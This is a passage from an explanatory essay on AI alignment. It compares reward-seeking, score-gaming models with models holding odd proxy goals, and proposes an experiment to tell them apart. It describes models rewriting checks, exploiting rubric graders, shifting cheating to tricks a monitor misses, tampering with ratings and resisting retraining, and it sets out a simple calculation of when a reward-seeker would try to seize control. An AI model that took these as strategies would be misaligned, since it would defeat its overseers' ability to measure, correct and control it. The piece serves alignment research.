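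Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, expects training to miss this target at first. He hopes that a mostly corrigible AI would let developers correct what training missed, as in Christiano's basin. But near misses can be unsafe. An AI that is only slightly corrigible might try to remove that tendency to protect its other goals. As it learns to be competent, an AI might also learn to protect itself from interference, which would make it less corrigible. Harms doesn't know which of these pressures would be strongest, or how large the basin is.

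He also worries that developers would stop too soon. An AI might accept every correction in the laboratory, and its developers might release it without finding the situations in which it would refuse correction. Even an AI that hits the target exactly could do great harm if the people controlling it wanted it to.

In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen doubts that aiming for corrigibility alone would make a superintelligent AI behave better on a sufficiently early attempt. Both sides lack evidence. A summary of Robert Wiblin's podcast interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, reports that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it.

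### Cheap wants and bribes

Some signal-gaming systems might accept correction for a different reason, which is that they want very little. A reward-seeker that cares only about its current score loses nothing it values if developers retrain it tomorrow. Mallen thinks one copy would report another copy's misbehaviour if doing so earned it reward. As long as such an AI appeared to cooperate, developers could also give it most of what it wants using almost no resources, since it wants only a high score.

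Redwood Research calls the idea of satisfying an AI's desire for reward quite speculative. An AI that already has a high score may put less effort into its work. If it also has a more ambitious goal, satisfying its desire for reward could leave that goal to determine its behavior. Anyone else who can offer a reward can also bribe it. For example, an ambitious AI could promise high scores to copies that help it take control.

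Whether an AI with an idiosyncratic proxy resists retraining depends on whether the proxy is a habit or a goal. The language models that refused harmless requests didn't resist the training that reduced those refusals. But the assistant that values each future visit from the baker would have a reason to resist retraining if it pursued visits as a goal and understood what retraining would do.

### When a system becomes more capable

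Yudkowsky thinks that hitting a visible target exactly would be fatal if the system were powerful enough. An AI can get high ratings by doing what people want, but also by deceiving the raters or replacing them with something else that gives high ratings. Once it could do this reliably, the best way to secure high ratings would be to kill everyone who might interfere and keep control of the reward. Hitting the target more accurately would not help, because the danger comes from the target itself.

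Yudkowsky doesn't expect training to produce such a precise rating-maximizer. He again uses evolution to argue that even intensive training on an exact, simple objective doesn't make a system pursue that objective in new situations. So he rejects much of the first half of the hypothesis. He expects disaster from odd proxies as well.

Mallen is less certain that a desire for reward would lead directly to a takeover, because people can satisfy it so cheaply. A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Let full success in taking control be worth 1 to the AI, failure 0 and continued cooperation g. If p is the chance of success, the AI prefers to try when

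p > g.

If developers reliably give a reward-seeker nearly everything it wants, g might be 0.99, and it would cooperate unless it was almost certain to win. If an assistant wants every person on Earth to consult it daily for centuries, cooperation might give it only a twentieth of what it wants (g = 0.05), and it would try to win even if its chance of success were just over 5%.

But the difference comes from how much the AI wants, not from whether its goal concerns the signal. An assistant that merely enjoyed mentioning goblins would also be easy to satisfy. And g can fall for a reward-seeker if it doubts that people will keep their agreements. Mallen thinks that wildly superhuman reward-seekers would probably take control because force would be more reliable than trusting people.

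He also warns that a modest goal may give way to a more ambitious one. One copy of an AI might adopt an ambitious goal by chance, or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and spread that goal to other copies through shared files or memory. An AI that only wants to get a high score now has little reason to preserve that goal, so a longer-term goal might replace it. An AI that began by gaming its training signal could end up with a goal that its developers would have classed as an odd proxy.

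Yudkowsky adds that greater capability can reveal several problems at once. An AI can't seriously consider overpowering its developers until it has a realistic chance of succeeding, so tests on weaker systems may not show what it would decide. Developers could try to simulate such situations earlier, but they would first have to foresee them.

### When almost-right values are worse

Brian Tomasik argues in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that an AI with almost-right values could cause more suffering than one with unrelated values. An AI that is nearly right about human values might create enormous numbers of conscious minds and get something important wrong, whereas one that wants only paperclips has no interest in creating such minds for their own sake.

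In one of his examples, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression or other mental illnesses. This fits the second half of the hypothesis well. Happiness is an abstract target, and the error might not show up in training because the AI couldn't yet create minds.

Tomasik's more extreme example is a sign error. An AI represents human values perfectly, but a fault reverses its goal, so it produces whatever people value least. He considers this a toy case and hopes it is unrealistic. An AI with reversed values would score terribly in training, so this would count as a near miss there only if the reversal happened afterward.

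For someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, a sign error could do far more harm than preventing all future suffering would do good. Tomasik supposes that the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. On this deliberately simple calculation, giving an AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a sign error exceeds one in a million.

He also suggests that the risk from near misses first rises and then falls as alignment research improves. The risk is low at first because AI isn't yet aimed at human values, and it would disappear if research became good enough to hit them exactly. But he doesn't conclude that near misses are worse overall. An AI with almost-right values might at least avoid creating the worst agonies, while a paperclip-maker might simulate suffering minds if that helped it make paperclips.

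### How much evidence supports each comparison

| Question | Signal-gaming | Idiosyncratic proxy | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers predict it? | Often its direction: relying on users' ratings encourages flattery | Seldom: rewarding playfulness produced goblins | Experiments and incidents, but no matched comparison |
| Can they notice it? | Often at first: a reward-seeker might accept an honest test, though a deployment-influence seeker would not | Easily if it affects everyday answers, but perhaps not before a widower receives a timetable | Some incidents; argument for honest tests and hidden goals |
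| Does the system resist correction? | Perhaps not if it wants only its current score; more likely if it wants to stay in use | Not if it is a habit, such as refusing certain words; possibly if it is a goal, such as future visits | Experiments on habits; argument alone for goals |
| Does the harm grow with capability? | Yes: from flattering a user to seizing control of the ratings | Yes if the goal is ambitious: from encouraging one baker's dependence to seeking everyone's | Mostly argument |

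The attack by OpenAI agents on an outside company in July 2026 is some evidence about growing harm. If METR was right that the agents were mainly interested in the test's scorer, then signal-gaming by capable systems can hurt people uninvolved in the training. There is no such case for an equally capable system with an odd proxy, so the incident can't show which kind of error becomes dangerous faster.

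The claim that small errors in following present preferences are safer than small errors in long-term values rests on argument alone. So do the claims that developers could keep a powerful reward-seeker content, that perfect pursuit of ratings would be fatal, and that almost-right values could cause more suffering than unrelated ones. Researchers could test the first two of these four claims on weaker systems, for instance by giving AIs slightly wrong goals and seeing which accept retraining. Yudkowsky would expect some results not to hold for stronger systems.

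## Changing what the signal measures, and testing the hypothesis

A company that dislikes its assistant's errors can change how it scores answers, and each change also tests the hypothesis. If visibility determines the kind of error, making the score reflect more of welfare should lead the assistant to game the score instead of pursuing odd proxies. If the refined hypothesis is right and contrast cases matter more, a change should help only where it makes the better answer score higher.

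### Ratings that wait for the consequences

The would-be baker rates the assistant's advice before she opens her shop, so her rating depends on what she expects to happen, which the assistant can influence. For example, suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and values a suitable one at 1 and an unsuitable one at −1. If she believes with probability q that the recommended set is suitable, she expects a value of 2q − 1. If the assistant falsely claims that the set has 8K resolution and q rises to 0.9, she expects a value of 0.8 but gets −1. If she rated the advice after delivery, her rating would reflect the television instead of the claim.

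*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this difference. Letting real people make bad purchases would be slow and unethical, so a language model simulates the shopper's decision and its outcome, and the rating comes afterwards. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed about the product, so exaggeration no longer raises the rating, even if the simulation is inaccurate. But an assistant could still learn to recommend products that turn out better in the simulation than in reality.

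In their main test, a chatbot advised a shopper on three products at a time and could see the products' true features, which the shopper couldn't. The shopper's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something without the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. When the researchers trained on immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both.

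They then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. But before they knew the outcome, they were as satisfied as the other customers.

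This result fits the original hypothesis poorly. The shopper's utility is an abstract target, but training on immediate ratings led to signal-gaming through false claims that raised the score. The refined hypothesis fits better. When a false claim outscores the truth, the episode is a contrast case that favours the wrong goal, and rating it in hindsight reverses which goal it favours.

The three-feature example suggests that better ratings can also expose an odd proxy that gaming had hidden. Liang and colleagues didn't look for such a proxy, but they found that the improvement spread beyond shopping. On tests for invented facts, average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training and fell to 0.43 after ordinary training.

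Ratings given in hindsight can reflect only the consequences that raters are shown. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything learned nothing new, so their later ratings couldn't reflect a good television they had missed. An assistant trained on such ratings might learn to discourage purchases, much as Williams and colleagues' model learned to talk people out of travelling.

### Writing good advice down as a checklist

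Instead of waiting for consequences, a company can write down in advance what a good answer contains. In rubric-based training, each question comes with a list of weighted criteria. A language model acting as grader decides which ones an answer meets, and the score is

weight of the criteria met / total weight.

Suppose an answer to the baker's question earns 3 points each for mentioning rent, food-safety rules and the option of starting smaller, and 1 point for inventing no figures. A short, accurate answer that covers two of the topics scores 7 out of 10, while a longer one that covers all three but invents a figure for the local rent scores 9.

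Each criterion makes a piece of good advice almost visible to the signal, so the hypothesis predicts that a model will learn to game the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that this happens in two ways. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions, and had three much stronger models check the grader's verdicts.

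The first problem was grader error. With GPT‑4o-mini as grader, the training score kept rising after the score given by the three stronger models had levelled off. Among medical criteria that the grader had only just begun to credit, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With gpt-oss-120b, a better grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

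The second problem was the rubric itself. Even after training with the better grader, the verdict depended on whether the judges used it. Three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

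Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting explains this. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advising the user to see a healthcare provider, which a model can meet by adding the same disclaimer to every answer.

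The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers didn't change the balance of the rubrics and retrain. They also ran each configuration only once, and all their judges were language models, which might share a bias against long answers.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template, such as a bulleted summary at the top of every answer, earns a high score less reliably. This might discourage templates, but it can't penalize anything the full list omits. If the criteria have equal weights and the same number drop out each time, an answer's average score equals its score on the full list.

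### When the check becomes a target

Rubrics show the drawbacks of making welfare more visible. Suppose welfare is V + H, where V is the part the checklist covers and H is the rest. Adding a criterion moves something from H to V. Training can now protect it, but the assistant can also satisfy only the criterion's wording, or pursue V at the expense of H. The assistant that scored 9 by inventing a rent figure pursued V at the expense of H.

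The same thing can happen to a rule against gaming. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a model combines given numbers to reach a total and returns both its solution and the program that checks it. The model earns its reward if the check passes, so it can cheat by rewriting the check or changing the puzzle. The researchers can still compute whether it solved the original puzzle.

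In one experiment, models received less reward whenever they cheated. Cheating in this environment always means altering a file, so simply comparing files can catch every case. The penalties brought cheating below 20%, while the rate of real solutions kept rising.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same puzzles with a weaker monitor. The monitor caught models that replaced the check with one that always passes, but missed every other trick. With a penalty for detected cheating, the model stopped replacing the check. Instead, in about 26% of its answers, it removed the rule that each number may appear only once. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

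So a penalty worked when the detector covered every way of cheating, but otherwise it shifted the cheating to ways the detector missed. Nobody can list every way the advice assistant could mislead a baker, so the second experiment is the closer comparison.

### Approval for an action not taken

Another approach aims to remove the incentive to tamper without having to detect tampering. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed asking the overseer about a different action from the one the system takes.

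Suppose the advice assistant can either give advice, which an overseer would rate at 8, or tamper with the ratings database, which the overseer would rate at 1. Tampering adds 10 points to the next rating. Ordinary training therefore favours tampering, which earns 11, over advice, which earns 8.

Under decoupled approval, the assistant picks two actions independently. It carries out the first, a, and asks the overseer about the second, b. The update is then proportional to

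(A(b) + C(a)) · ∇ log p(b | x),

where A(b) is the overseer's honest opinion of b and C(a) is the distortion that a causes. If the assistant tampers a tenth of the time, the distortion adds an average of 1 point to the recorded rating of both options. Advice then averages 9 and tampering 2, so the honest gap of 7 points survives and training favours advice.

The cancellation works only if tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. It would fail if the assistant could alter the database so that only tampering got a high rating. Uesato and colleagues proved their result for a particular class of distortions and reported that the method also worked in simulated three-dimensional environments where agents could tamper with their feedback.

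Decoupling protects the record of the overseer's opinion but doesn't improve the opinion itself. An overseer who likes flattering answers will approve of them whether or not the assistant gives them. If the hypothesis is right, an assistant trained this way should stop gaming the database but keep gaming the overseer.

There is also a conflict with hindsight. An action the assistant never takes has no consequences to observe, so the overseer has to judge it by foresight. A simulation like Liang and colleagues' could supply simulated consequences, but the assistant could then learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes.

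Ward and colleagues apply a related idea to monitors. Their method, GRAFT, adds two groups of new neurons to a model. When the monitor flags an answer as cheating, the update changes only one group, which the developers delete after training. The monitor's verdict never changes an answer's score, so fooling the monitor doesn't raise the score. Before the deletion, the model replaced the check in up to 38% of its answers to the number puzzles. Afterwards, it hardly cheated, even in ways the monitor couldn't detect, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the model they started from. This shows that a flawed check can be useful if the system gains nothing by fooling it, though it doesn't show that decoupled approval works in language models.

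### Permission to exploit the score

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions used in training but not the scores. Developers add a request for the behaviour they don't want to the training prompts, then remove it before release. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts included an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained without the instruction. Although every training example was a cheat, two of the four instructions they tried produced a model that programmed better than the one they started with.

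*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the mechanism as explaining the behaviour away. Training rewards an answer y to a question x by making it more likely than it was. If the instruction has already made y more likely, less remains to learn:

remaining reward = original reward − β · ln(p_told(y | x) / p_normal(y | x)).

The two probabilities are the untrained model's chances of giving y with and without the instruction, and β sets the scale. Suppose half the training answers cheat in one particular way, and the untrained model would do so 1% of the time normally and 40% when told to. With β = 1, the original reward is ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9, and the remaining reward is ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.2. This agrees with Wichers and colleagues' finding that instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards. The correlations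 were between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where the comparison worked.

If visibility alone determined the kind of error, inoculation shouldn't matter, because the score records exactly what it did before. The refined hypothesis offers an explanation for why it does. Without an instruction to cheat, a model that aims for a high score cheats and one that does what people ask doesn't, so the signal rewards the first. Both models cheat when the instruction is added, so the episode is no longer a contrast case.

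Inoculation can also prevent a model from learning an odd proxy. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model to score restaurant reviews using data in which all the favourable reviews, and no others, mentioned ambience. The model learned to rely on ambience, and its accuracy fell when they reversed the pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambience had higher scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, while naming food or shoe size instead worked much worse. Developers therefore have to know about an error before they can inoculate against it, which is easier for flattery than for an unusual error such as a fondness for goblins.

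Most of these experiments trained models to copy examples. Results from reinforcement learning are more mixed. Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once they removed the instruction, but the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered. Ward and colleagues found that inoculation reduced cheating without eliminating it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that models with inoculating prompts began trying risky advice earlier in training. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that inoculated models that cheated scored about as well on tests of wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat.

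The unwanted behaviour also remains in the model. In a separate paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) brought it back with a prompt as simple as "You are evil". *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) measured this on programming problems, using a version of the method that adds clean examples. Without inoculation, Qwen3.6-27B hard-coded answers 96% of the time. Inoculation cut this to 5% under prompts that didn't ask for hard-coding. When a user typed the training instruction, the inoculated model's rate was 76%, compared with 32% for the original model given the same instruction.

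Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with an invented token that users can't type. The rate under the typed instruction fell to 30% for Qwen, but only to 74% for another model, Gemma. The method also failed to prevent sycophancy and harassment.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labelling each training score with the strength of the grader that gave it, in the hope that a model will learn how to behave under a stronger grader. Its experiments are deliberately small. If the approach works, it will be by encouraging the model to represent its grader. According to the refined hypothesis, representing the grader is a condition for inventing new ways to game the score.

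### An experiment with known welfare

In all these studies, researchers changed the signal without comparing matched systems whose developers had different targets. A simulated town would allow that comparison. Its residents ask the AI for advice about shops, jobs and money, and a formula computes each resident's welfare from savings, health and the ability to manage alone. The experimenters know the formula, while simulated raters see only the conversation.

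Parts of this design already exist. Countdown-Code pairs an exact measure of success with a score that models can game, and Liang and colleagues' shops have a known utility. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers give a grader known biases and watch a model discover them.

The experimenters would train copies of one language model under three conditions.

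| Condition | Instruction in the training prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings as a visible target | Earn a high rating | The rating |
| Welfare as an abstract target | Leave the user better off | The rating |
| Welfare as a visible target | Leave the user better off | True welfare |

The first two conditions have identical scoring, so any difference in their results comes from the instruction. The last two have identical instructions, so any difference comes from the scoring. Comparing only ratings scored by raters with welfare scored by the formula would not separate the two effects, because both the instruction and the scoring change.

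Two other settings control the contrast cases. The first is how often a written plan is the wrong response. Good advice always includes a plan in ordinary episodes, but in 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% of episodes, a plan costs 4 points of both rating and welfare. The second is how often raters are wrong. In 0%, 5% or 20% of episodes, a flattering answer earns 2 points more than an honest one and leaves the user worse off. When plans are wrong in 5% of episodes, either target has a margin of 0.2 over plans. When raters are wrong in 20% of episodes, welfare has a margin of −0.4 against flattery.

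The total stays at 10,000 episodes, with contrast cases replacing ordinary ones. Khalifa and colleagues also kept the total fixed, at 2,000 examples, when they varied the share of cheating examples, so the amount of data can't explain the differences they found. In one small model, a 5% share led to cheating in about 19% of answers after reinforcement learning, while shares of 10% and 20% led to rates of about 45–52%.

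Raters' mistakes don't affect the third condition, so the design needs 2 × 4 × 3 + 4 = 28 combinations. Repeating each five times with different random seeds would make 140 runs.

The starting model also matters. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the puzzles, only two learned to cheat, although cheating was rewarded in every episode. They then took models that had not learned to cheat and gave them about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After the same reinforcement learning, one of these models cheated 96% of the time. When they removed the cheating examples first, the same model's cheating stayed near zero. Every copy in the proposed experiment should therefore begin with the same small tendency to flatter and offer plans.

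### Classifying the errors

After training, the experimenters stop updating the models and run two tests. In the first, they give paired copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader prefers and leave users' needs unchanged. In the second, they leave the grader unchanged and attach a written plan to whichever of two answers is worse in both rating and welfare.

| Follows a change in the grader? | Follows the plan? | Interpretation |
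|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model pursues its score |
| No | Yes | The model has an idiosyncratic proxy |
| Yes | Yes | It has both faults |
| No | No | It is on target, has a fixed trick such as flattery, or has a proxy that nobody planted |

A model that has only a habit of flattery would keep flattering after its grader's preferences changed. To detect such a habit, the experimenters would also have the original raters score each error. An error that scores well with them counts as gaming, even if the model has no concept of a grader.

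To test the refined hypothesis, the experimenters also need to know, before they see a model's errors, whether it represents its grader. Halfway through training, they could test whether each model follows its grader on an unrelated matter, such as programming style, and use the result to predict the errors it will later make when giving advice.

### Which results would count

The original and refined hypotheses differ most clearly at two extremes. In one, training never penalizes plans and raters are always right. In the other, training penalizes plans in 20% of episodes and rewards flattery in another 20%. These invented figures show what share of a model's errors would count as gaming in three possible outcomes.

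| Outcome | Ratings target, plans unpenalized | Ratings target, flattery rewarded | Welfare target, plans unpenalized | Welfare target, flattery rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the original hypothesis | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Supports the refined hypothesis | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Supports neither | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real results would probably be less tidy. If asking for high ratings makes a model think about its grader, the first two columns could exceed the last two even if the refined hypothesis is true. The halfway measurement should then account for the difference. If models that had followed their graders equally at the halfway point still made different errors under the two instructions, the target would matter in a way the refined hypothesis leaves out.

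The third condition separates the effect of visibility from the effect of choosing welfare as a goal. The experimenters could let each trained model edit its stored score. The original hypothesis gains support if models trained on true welfare edit the score about as often as models trained for ratings, and much more often than models with welfare as an abstract target. The refined hypothesis gains support if the models trained on true welfare instead offer plans whenever training never penalized plans, and otherwise behave well.

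Both hypotheses would be doubtful if errors varied as much between random seeds as between conditions, or if models kept choosing plans that training had penalized in a fifth of episodes. They would also be doubtful if every model came to follow its grader, whatever its instructions and data. That result would suggest that reinforcement learning itself produces reward-seeking, a possibility that the single training run of o3 left open.

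The town could also test the interventions, and the most specific prediction is about inoculation. A prompt that asks for flattery should reduce flattery and not affect plans, and a prompt that asks for plans should do the reverse. If either prompt reduced both errors, inoculation would be working through something more general than the contrast cases.

### What a small town cannot settle

The experiment would have to use fairly small models, which already differ in ways that nobody can fully explain. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same growth in exploited grading errors in models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, which suggests that some results hold across sizes. But in Khalifa and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after seeing examples of cheating, while a Qwen model of similar size cheated almost every time. The experimenters would need to test several model families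 before claiming a general pattern, and a steady trend across small models might not continue in much larger ones.

A more capable system might also recognize the town as a test. If it wanted to stay in use, it could ignore changes in the grader during the experiment and respond to them later. Training on documents is also a limited way to change a model's beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* found that it could convince a model that cheating was compatible with good behaviour, but didn't protect the model from wider misalignment, whereas an inoculating prompt did. A model can apparently give the right answers about a belief without the belief shaping what it learns.

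The town contains only the options and proxies its designers put there, but a capable system could find ways to influence its raters that no designer had considered.

Finally, welfare in the town is calculated with a formula. A model trained on its output could learn the formula without caring about people, and a model that did care about people might score badly wherever the formula mismeasured what is good for them.
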